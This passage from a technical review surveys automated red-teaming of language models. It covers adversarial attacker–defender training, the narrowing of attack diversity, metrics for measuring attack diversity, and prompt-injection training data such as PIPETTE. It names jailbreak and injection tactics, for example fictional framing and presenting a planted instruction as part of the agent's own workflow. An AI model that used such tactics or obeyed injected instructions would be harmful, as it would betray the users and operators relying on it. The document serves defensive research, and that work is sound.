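|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 |

With the larger attacker, AdvGRPO matched AdvGame on HarmBench but did much worse on WildJailbreak and DAN. During training, its attacker came to frame requests in a narrow set of ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest this may explain the weakness on DAN, but they didn't test this by training a defender on more varied attacks.

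The harmless prompts in the training data may be another reason. AdvGRPO's defender was trained on disguised harmful requests but only plain harmless ones. In the WildJailbreak experiments, disguised harmless prompts helped greatly against DAN, probably by keeping the model from simply refusing the attacker's style. Consistent with this, AdvGRPO with the larger attacker raised over-refusal on WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts from 0.8 to 11.2 percent. But training on disguised harmless prompts can't be enough by itself, because Self-RedTeam does this and still improved very little on DAN.

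The attacker also has to be strong enough at the start. If both models begin untrained, the defender soon dominates, because resisting weak attacks is easier than finding new ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore trained the attacker alone first. Skipping this step raised the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 21.8 to 32.1 percent, although results varied widely between runs.

Two attempts to keep the attacks varied had little effect. A bonus for less predictable word choices increased diversity slightly but was hard to tune. Another method kept word choices from becoming too predictable but didn't change the attacker's main strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the training signal must reward different strategies, not just different words. They also suggest adding jailbreaks from other sources and using a diverse pool of defenders, the remedy OpenAI reported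 for GPT-Red.

### How much the attacks narrowed

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured this narrowing over three runs. Each run trained a 14B attacker with GRPO against a smaller defender, Phi-4-mini. The attacker received 24 updates and the defender 12.

At each checkpoint, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava converted the attacks into embeddings and measured the average distance d between attacks on the same request. The diversity score is the sum of these distances after training divided by the sum before training:

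Σ d(after) / Σ d(before)

The final scores fell to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, where 1 means no change. Meanwhile, the share of requests for which the first attack succeeded against the original defender rose from 0–4 percent to 58–85 percent.

In two of the runs, diversity first rose well above its starting level, to 1.41 in one and 1.66 in the other. Someone who stopped those runs early could therefore have concluded that training makes attacks more diverse.

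Tava also automatically sorted successful attacks into seven families of tactics. Fictional and hypothetical framing made up 14 percent of successes in the first three rounds of attacks and 63 percent in the last three. After the final update, this family accounted for 79 percent of successes in one run but 32 percent in another, where three other families were also in substantial use. Yet both runs had lost about the same amount of diversity by the embedding measure. The measure compares attacks on the same request, so an attacker that uses one tactic for fraud and another for weapons can still get a low score.

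Part of the loss comes from attack length, because longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings and the attacks grew longer in all three runs. Among attacks of similar length, the loss was smaller, at 28 to 32 percent. Tava also looked at interim results before deciding when to stop, which may make the final figures look more certain than they are.

The defender in these runs probably learned too slowly to force the attacker to change its attacks. The median share of attacks that beat the current defender rose from 4 percent in the first three rounds to 40 percent in the last three, so familiar attacks kept working. The attacker was also rewarded only for success, which encourages repetition. A slow defender is less likely to explain the narrowing in AdvGRPO, where the attacker's range of attacks still shrank even though the defender became much safer.

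Tava's result is consistent with Self-RedTeam's 17.8 percent gain because the baselines differ. Tava compared the attacker with itself before training, while Self-RedTeam compared it with an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Self-play could reduce diversity, but by less than training against a fixed defender would. Tava did not train an attacker against a fixed defender or test whether the narrower attacks left the trained defender more vulnerable to unfamiliar jailbreaks.

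### Supplying variety through the prompt

A developer can also vary the attacker's instructions. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write attacks for any goal described in ordinary language. For each goal, they asked a larger model to list 100 specific examples and 20 ways to disguise the request. Each training prompt gives the attacker one example and one disguise, so the prompts push it towards different attacks.

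The best version succeeded 85 percent of the time on the kinds of goal it had trained on, compared with 34 percent for the untrained model. On new kinds of goal, the rates were 29 and 21 percent. Successful attacks from the trained models were on average slightly less diverse than those from the untrained one. Among the trained models, the more successful ones produced more diverse attacks, but this comparison involves only three models, each trained against a different target. The fixed list of disguises may have prevented a larger loss of diversity, though it limits the attacks to tactics that the larger model could already generate.

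Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for attacks that differed from a set generated by the untrained model. In one setting, this made successful attacks more diverse than the untrained model's and raised the success rate on new kinds of goal. In the setting that had worked best without the extra reward, training collapsed and the model produced very few successful attacks. They did not train a defender on any of these attacks.

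## Measuring diversity by wording, embeddings and counts

Whether one attacker's prompts are more varied than another's depends on the measure. Most measures used in the experiments so far capture surface diversity, which is variety in the attacks' wording or text embeddings. They take little compute, but two of them can rank the same pair of attack sets in opposite orders. A set that uses only a few tactics can also score high on most of them.

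### The main measures

Self-BLEU compares wording. BLEU is a score from machine translation for how much a text overlaps with a group of reference texts. For a set of n prompts, self-BLEU scores each prompt against all the others and takes the average:

Self-BLEU = (1/n) Σᵢ BLEU(xᵢ, all xⱼ with j ≠ i)

BLEU = b · (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₖ is the share of the prompt's k-word sequences that also appear in a reference, and b lowers the score of prompts that are shorter than their references. A score near 1 means the prompts mostly repeat each other, so a lower score indicates more diversity. Su, Wegmann and colleagues note in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) that such word-overlap measures capture only surface variation. Larger sets also tend to score higher, because each prompt has more references to overlap with, so a fair comparison needs sets of equal size.

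Mean pairwise cosine distance compares embeddings. If eᵢ is the embedding of prompt i, the measure is

D = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

The distance is 0 for identical prompts and about 1 for unrelated ones. Lee et al., Yun et al. and Diao et al. compute it with versions of MiniLM, a small embedding model.

A cluster count is the number of groups left after merging similar items. The simplest version links every pair of items whose similarity is at least a threshold t and counts the connected groups. The items can be whole prompts or, as in WildTeaming's count of 5,688, definitions of tactics.

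Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed an idea from ecology, where researchers summarise a population by its "effective number" of species. To compute the score, one puts the similarities between all pairs of prompts into an n × n matrix K, with 1 on the diagonal, and finds the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of K/n. These sum to 1, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

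The score is 1 if all the prompts are identical and equals the number of prompts if they are all completely dissimilar. A score of 5 means the set is as diverse as five completely dissimilar prompts. The score also depends on how common each prompt is. If a set consists of two completely dissimilar prompts repeated many times, its score is 2 when they are equally common and about 1.4 when one makes up 90 percent of the set. A cluster count would be 2 in both cases.

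Yun and colleagues introduced categorical distance for *Active Attacks*. Llama Guard 2 assigns each prompt to one of 11 categories of harm, such as privacy or hate, or to a twelfth category for non-toxic prompts. Each prompt is represented by a list of twelve numbers, with a 1 for its category and 0 elsewhere, and the measure is the mean pairwise cosine distance between these lists. The distance is 0 for two prompts in the same category and 1 otherwise, so the mean is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts belong to different categories. For a large set this is about 1 − Σ p², where p is the share of prompts in each category. Six equally common categories give 0.83.

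### Two sets that the measures rank differently

Suppose two attack sets have 100 prompts each. Set A has two groups of 50 identical prompts, with a similarity of 0 between the groups. Set B has ten groups of 10 identical prompts, with a similarity of 0.5 between any two groups.

Each set has 4,950 pairs of prompts. In set A, 2,500 pairs come from different groups and have a distance of 1, so the mean distance is 2,500/4,950, or 0.51. In set B, 4,500 pairs come from different groups, but their distance is only 0.5, so the mean is 2,250/4,950, or 0.45.

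Set A has two non-zero eigenvalues, both 0.5, so its Vendi score is exactly 2. Set B has one eigenvalue of 0.55, which reflects what all ten groups have in common, and nine of 0.05, which reflect their differences. Its score is exp(−0.55 log 0.55 − 9 × 0.05 log 0.05), or 5.35.

| Measure | Set A | Set B | More diverse set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | 1 | 1 | Neither |
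| Mean pairwise cosine distance | 0.51 | 0.45 | A |
| Vendi score | 2 | 5.35 | B |
| Clusters at a threshold of 0.75 | 2 | 10 | B |
| Clusters at a threshold of 0.4 | 2 | 1 | A |

Self-BLEU is 1 for both sets because every prompt has an exact copy among its references. The other measures conflict because they weight the parts of diversity differently. Su and colleagues use a standard division of diversity into variety (the number of categories), balance (how evenly the items are spread over them) and disparity (how different the categories are from each other). The two sets are equally balanced, but B has more variety and A has more disparity.

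Mean distance increases very little as a set gains groups beyond the first few. If a large set has m equal groups that are completely dissimilar, its mean distance is about 1 − 1/m. This is 0.5 for two groups, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred, while the Vendi score is 2, 10 and 100. Friedman and Dieng make the same objection to average dissimilarity.

The similarities alone don't show whether set B is a better attack mix than set A. If B's ten groups are ten tactics applied to the same request, the shared request could account for the similarity of 0.5, and B is much broader than A. But if they are ten rewordings of one tactic and A contains two distinct tactics, A is broader.

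Su and colleagues tested whether 21 embedding-based diversity measures put series of datasets in the right order when only variety, balance or disparity changed. Mean pairwise distance did well on simulated data, but its average correlation with the right order fell by about half on Wikipedia sentences. Su and colleagues advise against using it at all. On the same sentences, the average correlation was 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.88 for Graph Entropy, the best measure, where 1 is a perfect order.

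Their results also depended on the embedding model. Mean distance measured variety and balance poorly with MiniLM but reasonably well with the much larger Qwen3 model. The three attack papers that use mean distance with MiniLM therefore rely on a poor combination. However, the categories in this benchmark were Wikipedia topics, and a measure that tracks topics well may still track tactics poorly.

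### Counting distinct successes on the same request

Jiang and colleagues wanted a measure that would penalise an attacker for finding one jailbreak and repeating it. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, they give each method 30 tries at each harmful request and count the distinct successful attacks, where two attacks are distinct if their embedding similarity is below 0.75. If Sᵢ is the share of requests with at least i distinct successes, the multi-attack score is

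(S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₄ + S₅)/5

A method that finds exactly one attack for every request scores 20 percent. The five shares add up to the average number of distinct successes per request, counting at most five for each. The last column of the table converts the scores for Vicuna-7B this way. AutoDAN, one of the methods compared, varies human-written jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm.

| Method | Ordinary ASR | Multi-attack score | Distinct successes per request (at most 5) |
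|---|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming | 93.1% | 88.1 | 4.4 |
| PAIR | 94.3% | 59.5 | 3.0 |
| AutoDAN | 89.3% | 19.4 | 1.0 |

The methods look about equally good by ordinary ASR, with PAIR slightly ahead. But the multi-attack score shows that AutoDAN found one attack for nearly every request and almost never a second. On GPT-4, WildTeaming and PAIR again had similar ordinary ASRs, at 79.9 and 78.6 percent, but their multi-attack scores were 60.1 and 44.9.

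The score depends on success as well as variety, because a method that succeeds more often has more attacks among which to find five distinct ones. Part of WildTeaming's lead over PAIR may therefore come from its higher success rate per try. On Vicuna-7B, WildTeaming needed an average of 2.82 tries for a first success, compared with 3.55 for PAIR.

Distinct attacks can also share a tactic. In the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues had every WildTeaming attack dictate the opening of the answer, because PAIR's instructions also mention this tactic. They sampled the other tactics at random. In a smaller test on Vicuna-7B, WildTeaming scored 86.8 with the fixed tactic and 80.5 without it, presumably because more of the attacks worked with it. PAIR scored 56.1, so WildTeaming's lead doesn't depend on the fixed tactic.

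### When the topic hides the tactic

A prompt about fraud and one about weapons have quite different embeddings even if they use the same role-play. In a set that covers many requests, differences in topic can therefore outweigh differences in tactic.

Jiang and colleagues compared WildTeaming and PAIR on Vicuna-7B. Among the first five successful attacks on the same request, the average similarity was 0.722 for WildTeaming and 0.790 for PAIR. When they pooled the successful attacks on all requests, the averages were almost the same, at 0.527 and 0.530, even though WildTeaming's attacks contained 55 clusters of tactics and PAIR's contained 27. Nearly all pairs in the pool concern different requests, so the pooled average mostly reflects how varied the requests are, and these were the same for both methods.

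AutoRed probably benefits from the same effect. Its harder set had a mean distance of 0.83, the highest of the methods Diao and colleagues compared, although its prompts differ mostly in profession and subject.

Categorical distance measures diversity of topic better than cosine distance does. Yun and colleagues introduced it because attacks from earlier methods could have a fairly high cosine distance and still fall into one category. But it doesn't measure diversity of tactics, so one role-play template applied equally to all 11 categories of harm would score 0.91, while a hundred different tactics applied only to fraud requests would score 0.

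Comparing only attacks on the same request removes most of the effect of topic. The multi-attack score does this, but it misses variety that appears only between requests, as does Tava's measure of how attacks narrowed during training.

Clustering the definitions of tactics instead of the prompts also removes most of the topic, and it works across requests, but it measures the range of tactics rather than how much the prompts differ. AutoDAN's successful attacks on Vicuna-7B were almost identical, with an average similarity of 0.969, yet they contained 36 clusters of tactics, more than PAIR's 27. This is probably because AutoDAN starts from long human-written jailbreaks that pack many tactics into one prompt. Training on its attacks would expose a model to many tactics, but nearly always in the same combination and wording.

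### Rewording and the choice of threshold

An attacker can also change the characters, setting and length of a prompt without changing the tactic. Suppose a set contains 100 rewordings of one attack, each with a similarity of 0.8 to every other. The mean distance is 0.2 and the Vendi score is 4.1, although there is only one tactic. With 1,000 such rewordings, the mean distance is still 0.2, but the Vendi score rises to 6.6. It would probably rise less with real rewordings, since some would be near-copies of others. Still, a larger set can get a higher Vendi score without any new tactics, so someone comparing sets of different sizes could mistake volume for breadth.

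Counting only successful attacks doesn't solve this, because all the rewordings may work. Removing the topic doesn't either, because the rewordings can all make the same request.

Measured diversity also depends on what the distance is measured from. Diao and colleagues compared attacks both with the plain requests they came from and with each other. For CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as encrypted text and code, the average distance was 0.75 from the original requests but only 0.29 between attacks. The corresponding distances were 0.78 and 0.50 for AutoDAN, and 0.78 and 0.47 for GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to each request. A shared template can move every prompt far from its original while making the prompts more alike. Distance from the original therefore indicates how heavily a method rewrites a request, but is a poor measure of how varied the resulting attacks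 are.

A cluster count can treat small rewordings as one attack, but the result depends on the threshold. In the worked example, lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.4 reduced set B from ten clusters to one and reversed the ranking. Friedman and Dieng object to threshold-based measures partly because someone has to choose the threshold.

The choice of threshold could greatly affect the multi-attack score. The threshold of 0.75 lies between the average similarity of WildTeaming's first five successes (0.722) and that of PAIR's (0.790), so a typical pair of WildTeaming attacks narrowly counts as distinct and a typical pair of PAIR attacks narrowly does not. At a threshold of 0.85, PAIR's score would probably rise a lot, while WildTeaming's has little room to rise because it is already close to the maximum. WildTeaming might well still rank higher, but the size of the gap depends partly on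 the threshold.

The same threshold can also be stricter in one comparison than in another. Attacks on the same request share its content, which raises their similarity, so two different tactics may not count as distinct even though they easily would if applied to unrelated requests. Comparing only attacks on the same request makes the threshold more consistent, but it doesn't show where to set it. As with the counts of mined tactics, the ranking should hold at several thresholds, and preferably with a second embedding model.

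### Diverse prompts that don't work

It's easy to write varied prompts if they don't have to work. Lee and colleagues note that an attacker writing at random would have the highest diversity. On Llama-2-7b-chat, their PPO attacker with a novelty bonus came close to this, with a mean distance of 0.85 and no successful prompts. The attacker trained on prompts collected by the GFlowNet had a lower distance, 0.68, but about 63 percent of its prompts worked. The novelty bonus rewarded prompts with low self-BLEU and low embedding similarity to earlier prompts, so the PPO attacker was trained partly on the quantity later used to measure its diversity.

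Categorical distance has a version of this problem because non-toxic prompts have their own category. If half of an attacker's prompts fall under privacy and the other half are non-toxic, the score is 0.5. An attacker whose prompts all work and are split equally between privacy and hate gets the same score. The score alone doesn't distinguish the two attackers, but Yun and colleagues plot it against the share of toxic prompts, which shows the difference.

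Counting successful attacks solves only this one of the four problems. The multi-attack score counts them by definition. Lee and colleagues do something similar when they group prompts into ranges of toxicity score and compute the mean distance within each range.

Friedman and Dieng recommend using the Vendi score together with a measure of quality, and *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) builds quality scores for individual items into the measure. For attacks, the quality score could be whether the prompt succeeds. Multiplying the Vendi score of all the prompts by the success rate can overstate how diverse the successful ones are. If an attacker writes 100 identical prompts that work and 100 completely dissimilar prompts that fail, the whole set has a Vendi score of 20. Multiplying that by the success rate of 50 percent gives 10, but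 the successful prompts alone have a Vendi score of 1.

Removing failed attacks also relies on a judge to identify them. For example, Llama Guard 2 mislabelled the question about tetanus as a successful attack, which added a category to the published examples from Active Attacks even though the question was not an attack.

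## Measuring coverage of tactics, and whether it predicts robustness

New wording or a new topic can raise a surface measure without adding a tactic. A better measure would be based on the tactics themselves, and a developer would also want evidence that models trained on higher-scoring sets resist more attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers such a measure and some of that evidence. It studies prompt injection, not jailbreaks, so the model has to finish the user's task and can't simply refuse. The measure should therefore carry over to jailbreaks more easily than the robustness results.

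### More successful attacks but no better defence

He et al. started with two existing methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which train an attacker model by reinforcement learning. Both try to prevent repetitive attacks. RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding attacks for differing in wording or embedding, and found that the attacker earned this reward by changing letter case or adding irrelevant text. PISmith rewards unpredictable word choices, with a bonus that shrinks once the attacker succeeds often. *PISmith* (2026) presents this bonus mainly as a way to keep the attacker learning when successes are rare.

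The team ran each method for 250 steps against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The 560 training tasks came from the AgentDyn benchmark, and each paired a user's request with an attacker's goal. For each method, they kept every successful attack and trained a copy of the target model on that collection in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught it to act as it would have without the attack. Reinforcement learning (RL) rewarded it for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's goal.

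They then attacked the trained models on 40 task pairs from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, with three methods not used in training. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates the formatting of chat messages. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, adapt to the target and get about 250 attempts per task. The last two columns give the worst-case ASR, the highest of the three success rates, with the number of tasks out of 40 in brackets.

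| Target | Source of attacks | Training tasks broken | Successful attacks collected | Worst-case ASR after RL | Worst-case ASR after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% (11) | 15.0% (6) |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% (19) | 12.5% (5) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% (10) | 15.0% (6) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% (11) | 20.0% (8) |

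PISmith broke twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, but the model trained with RL on PISmith's attacks did worse than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. Training on PISmith's attacks also gave worse results in both Llama settings, and better results only for Qwen with SFT.

Only one of these four differences is large, and the other three are one or two tasks out of 40. Even for 19 against 11, treating the tasks as independent samples gives a 95 percent interval of about −1 to 41 percentage points for the difference. Both models faced the same 40 tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more precise. The results show that breaking many more training tasks brought no visible benefit, but they don't show that PISmith's attacks make worse training data.

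He and colleagues also appear to have trained only one model per setting. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained with the same recipe still differ in which prompts break them, so results from single runs should be read with caution. In the one recipe tested, changing the safety data altered this pattern more than repeating the run did. The choice of data can therefore matter more than chance, but measuring how much more requires repeated runs.

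The two methods also made different numbers of attempts, because He and colleagues used each method's default batch size. RL-Hammer made 128 attempts per step and PISmith 64, for totals of 32,000 and 16,000 over 250 steps. On Qwen3-4B, about 13 percent of RL-Hammer's attempts and 45 percent of PISmith's succeeded. PISmith's higher rate could mean that it found one good tactic early and reused it, or that it was a better attacker. Both methods worked on four tasks per step, so RL-Hammer tried 32 attacks on a task at a time and PISmith 16, which might have given RL-Hammer more variety per task.

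The difference in collection size probably matters less than it seems. In the published schedule, RL training runs for 200 steps with 12 tasks each, and a quarter of the tasks contain no attack, so training draws about 1,800 attacks however many are in the collection. If all the RL runs used this schedule, they drew roughly the same number of attacks.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, also found that a jailbreak's success rate is a poor guide to its usefulness for defence. They ranked ten categories of jailbreak by their ASR on an undefended Llama-3-8B, and again by how much safer the model became when its prompt included examples from that category alone. The rank correlation was only 0.215. Role-play never succeeded but was the second most useful category, while optimised suffixes had the highest ASR but ranked seventh for usefulness. With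 ten categories, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7, and examples in a prompt may not work like training data. Still, the role-play result suggests that a developer who keeps only the attacks that succeed may discard useful ones.

### A dictionary of tactics

He and colleagues suspected that RL-Hammer and PISmith reused a few tactics across many tasks. To test this, they needed a measure that ignores task details, such as account numbers, which can dominate the embedding of a whole attack. *CoFiBreak* (2026) reports the same problem for jailbreaks and removes the part of the embedding that reflects the attacker's goal. The PIPETTE team instead measures descriptions of the tactics, in four steps:

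1. A small language model (Qwen3-1.7B) reads each successful attack and lists its tactics. For each one, it gives a name, the relevant passage and an explanation that leaves out the task.
2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector of length 1. The vectors form the columns of a matrix X.
3. Sparse dictionary learning finds 32 basic vectors that can be combined to approximate all the explanations.
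4. A language model names and describes each basic vector from the explanations closest to it, and the system merges near-duplicates.

The third step solves

min ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α Σ |γₖⱼ|, with every column of D at most 1 in length

The columns of D are the basic vectors, and γₖⱼ is how much of basic vector k goes into explanation j. The first term is small when the combinations reproduce the explanations well. The second penalises large coefficients and drives most of them to zero, so each explanation uses only a few basic vectors. A larger α makes the combinations sparser and less accurate.

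Clustering, as in WildTeaming, puts each description into exactly one group, so a description that blends two tactics lands in one of their groups or forms a third. A dictionary can represent it as a combination, for example 0.7 of one vector plus 0.6 of another. Two of the learned tactics are pretending that the user's task is already finished and presenting the planted instruction as an item in the agent's own workflow.

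The dictionary has 32 basic vectors before merging, however repetitive the attacks are, so the number of vectors is a poor measure of coverage. He and colleagues instead test how well the dictionary accounts for attacks from another source. The system extracts tactic descriptions from each new attack and finds the sparse combination of basic vectors that best matches each description. It then shows the five most important tactics to a grader, Qwen3-14B, which rates from 1 to 5 how completely they explain the new tactic. The Explainability Score is the average of these ratings over the descriptions, after each is rescaled to between 0 and 1.

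The grader splits the new tactic into components and gives critical ones a weight of 2 and others a weight of 1. Suppose a tactic has one critical component and two others, for a total weight of 4. If the known tactics match the critical component and one other, they cover 75 percent, which earns a rating of 3, or a score of 0.5 on a linear scale. If they match only the two minor components, they cover 50 percent, which would earn a 2, but the grader takes off a point for the missing critical component, so the rating is 1 and the score is 0. The Explainability Score is therefore not a percentage of tactics covered, and a tactic can score low even when it overlaps substantially with known ones.

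### Why the scores levelled off

Every 25 training steps, the team rebuilt the dictionary from all the successful attacks so far and scored it against ChatInject. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's stayed flat or drifted down after the first two rebuilds. The scores for PIPETTE-Red, the team's own attacker, rose to about 0.60 and 0.77.

These results fit the suspicion that the older methods kept reusing a few tactics, but the downward drift in PISmith's score exposes a weakness in the measure. The score fell even though the collection only grows and so can't lose a tactic. He and colleagues suggest that repeated tactics came to dominate the fit. With only 32 basic vectors, the best approximation can use several for variations of a common tactic and none for a rare one. The score therefore depends on how evenly tactics are represented in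 a set as well as which tactics it contains. That may suit a developer who cares about the training mix, but it means a flat score doesn't prove the attacker stopped finding new tactics.

ChatInject is also a narrow test of coverage because its attacks all imitate chat formatting. A set could contain many tactics unlike ChatInject's and still score low. Scoring each dictionary against several unrelated families of attack would better measure its general coverage. He and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not check the grader against human judgements.

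### Rewarding the attacker for new tactics

PIPETTE-Red turns the measure into a reward. A successful attack earns a coverage reward of 1 − ES, where ES is its Explainability Score under the current dictionary, and a failed attack earns none. A successful attack that known tactics explain completely therefore earns no coverage reward, and one with an ES of 0.25 earns 0.75.

A fixed dictionary would let the attacker find one new tactic and repeat it for the rest of training. The system therefore updates the dictionary every 25 steps with descriptions from attacks that scored below 0.5. It also keeps the old descriptions, because the attacker could otherwise return to a tactic after its description was removed.

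The attacker tries six attacks at a time on the same task. For success, coverage and correct formatting separately, the system subtracts the group's average reward from each attack's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then adds the three results with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If all six attacks succeed, five with a familiar tactic and one with a new tactic that earns a coverage reward of 0.75, their success scores are equal. On coverage, the attack with the new tactic is 2.24 standard deviations above the average and the others are 0.45 below it, so training favours the new tactic.

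However, dividing by the standard deviation can give random grader errors as much influence as a real new tactic. If the new attack had earned 0.05 instead of 0.75, it would still be 2.24 standard deviations above the average. The attacker might also learn to write familiar attacks that the small extractor describes in unfamiliar terms, much as earlier attackers exploited mistakes in harm classifiers. The rise in the ChatInject score is evidence against this, since odd descriptions of old tactics should not help explain attacks from another source.

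Training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks gave the lowest worst-case ASR in all four settings: 20.0 percent on Qwen3-4B and 10.0 percent on Llama-3.1-8B after RL, and 2.5 and 5.0 percent after SFT. Across the four settings, attacks succeeded on 15 of 160 tasks, compared with 33 after training on RL-Hammer's data and 43 after training on PISmith's. Each setting uses the same 40 tasks, so the effective sample is smaller than 160, but the advantage is probably not due to chance alone.

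The models did not gain this robustness by failing more often at ordinary work. Without any attack, the Llama model completed 29.90 percent of user tasks after SFT on PIPETTE-Red's data, compared with 15.46 and 16.49 percent after SFT on the two older sets. The untrained model completed 40.21 percent.

Whether the coverage reward caused the improvement is another matter. He and colleagues never ran PIPETTE-Red without it, and the attacker differs from the older ones in other ways:

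- It worked on 12 tasks per step, compared with 4, for a total of 3,000 visits to tasks instead of 1,000.
- It first learned to imitate some of AgentDojo's simpler attacks, so that it would write in the right format.
- On Llama-3.1-8B, it broke about 230 of the 560 training tasks, compared with about 141 for RL-Hammer and 153 for PISmith.

The Llama models therefore trained on a broader range of tasks, regardless of how varied the tactics were. The fairest comparison is with PISmith on Qwen3-4B, where the two attackers broke nearly the same number of tasks (about 395 and 385) with a similar number of attempts (18,000 and 16,000). After RL, attacks succeeded on 8 and 19 of the 40 test tasks, respectively. This is the best evidence in the study that tactics matter, although the number of visits and the starting point still differ.

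### Results for the full system

The full system also trains the defender with a new method, PIPETTE-Blue. The defender learns to check whether the latest material contains an instruction and whether each planned action serves the user's request. A further reward favours words that the model would be more likely to write if told to ignore the planted instruction than if told to follow it.

The study's only ablation concerns the defender. On Qwen3-4B, plain RL on PIPETTE-Red's attacks cut ChatInject's success rate from 46.19 to 3.57 percent. Adding the two checks lowered it to 2.38 percent, and adding the word-level reward lowered it to 1.43 percent. These additions improved usefulness more, raising the share of ordinary tasks completed from 59.79 to 64.95 percent.

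The full system also resisted the two adaptive searches better than existing training-based defences did. The table shows ASRs on the same 40 task pairs.

| Model | Defence | TAP | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
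| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in training only | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

The improvement on the two larger models is convincing even with 40 tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the untrained model already resisted most of these attacks, and PIPETTE leads Meta-SecAlign by one task against TAP and four against the genetic search. The 40 tasks came from those on which fixed attacks had already beaten an undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed in general. The search also used an attacker with only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might do better.

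The complete defences being compared differ in attack mix, training method and the reasoning the model does before acting. The comparison shows that the defence as a whole works well against these attacks, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of tactic coverage.

### How to test whether a measure predicts robustness

A measure predicts robustness if models trained on higher-scoring sets have lower ASRs on held-out attacks. To test this, researchers would need to build many attack sets of equal size, train the same model identically on each, and correlate the measure with the ASR. He et al. have only three attack sets per target, so the set with the highest coverage would also give the lowest ASR one time in three by chance. They also measured coverage against ChatInject and used ChatInject as one of the test attacks. A stronger test would measure coverage against one family of attacks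 and robustness against another.

About 29 training sets would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. The test also needs enough attacks. With 40 tasks and an ASR near 27.5 percent, sampling error has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. If the true ASRs vary by the same amount between training sets, sampling error alone would shrink the measured correlation by about 30 percent.

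The test attacks must also differ from the training attacks in a known way. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, show how to do this for guard models, which flag unsafe conversations. They trained their own guard models on a dataset restricted to exclude seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, and tested the models on those seven. They then had a language model check samples of the training data for the property that made each test set new, and it usually found that property in under 1 percent of the sampled data. A study of attack mixes could check its training data for held-out tactics in the same way.

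*TRIDENT* (2025) describes a small experiment that separates tactics from wording and topic. Its researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on three sets with the same harmful instructions. One set used only past-tense rewrites, another used only ReNeLLM, and the third used varied tactics while matching the others in diversity of wording and topic. The model trained on the third set was the safest. This supports the idea that tactics matter separately from wording, but three sets are too few to show how closely robustness follows a measure of diversity.

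### A study of safety detectors

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, come closer to the required design, though they trained detectors of bad answers instead of models that resist attacks. They used activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations to push its answers towards a chosen fault, such as sycophancy. Using four steering methods at seven strengths each, they made 28 sets of faulty answers for each of four faults. They trained one detector on each set, 112 in all, with the same recipe and the same number of examples per fault.

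To rate each steering setting, they also had the steered model answer a separate set of validation prompts. They scored the answers for success (how clearly the fault showed), coherence and diversity, then correlated these scores with the detectors' AUROC (the same measure as Fomin's AUC above). The last two columns use a harmonic mean, which is low if any of the values it combines is low.

| Fault | Success | Coherence | Success and coherence | Success, coherence and n-gram diversity |
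|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | −0.77 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Sycophancy | −0.41 | −0.69 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Unfaithfulness | −0.57 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.27 |
| Toxicity | −0.79 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.43 |

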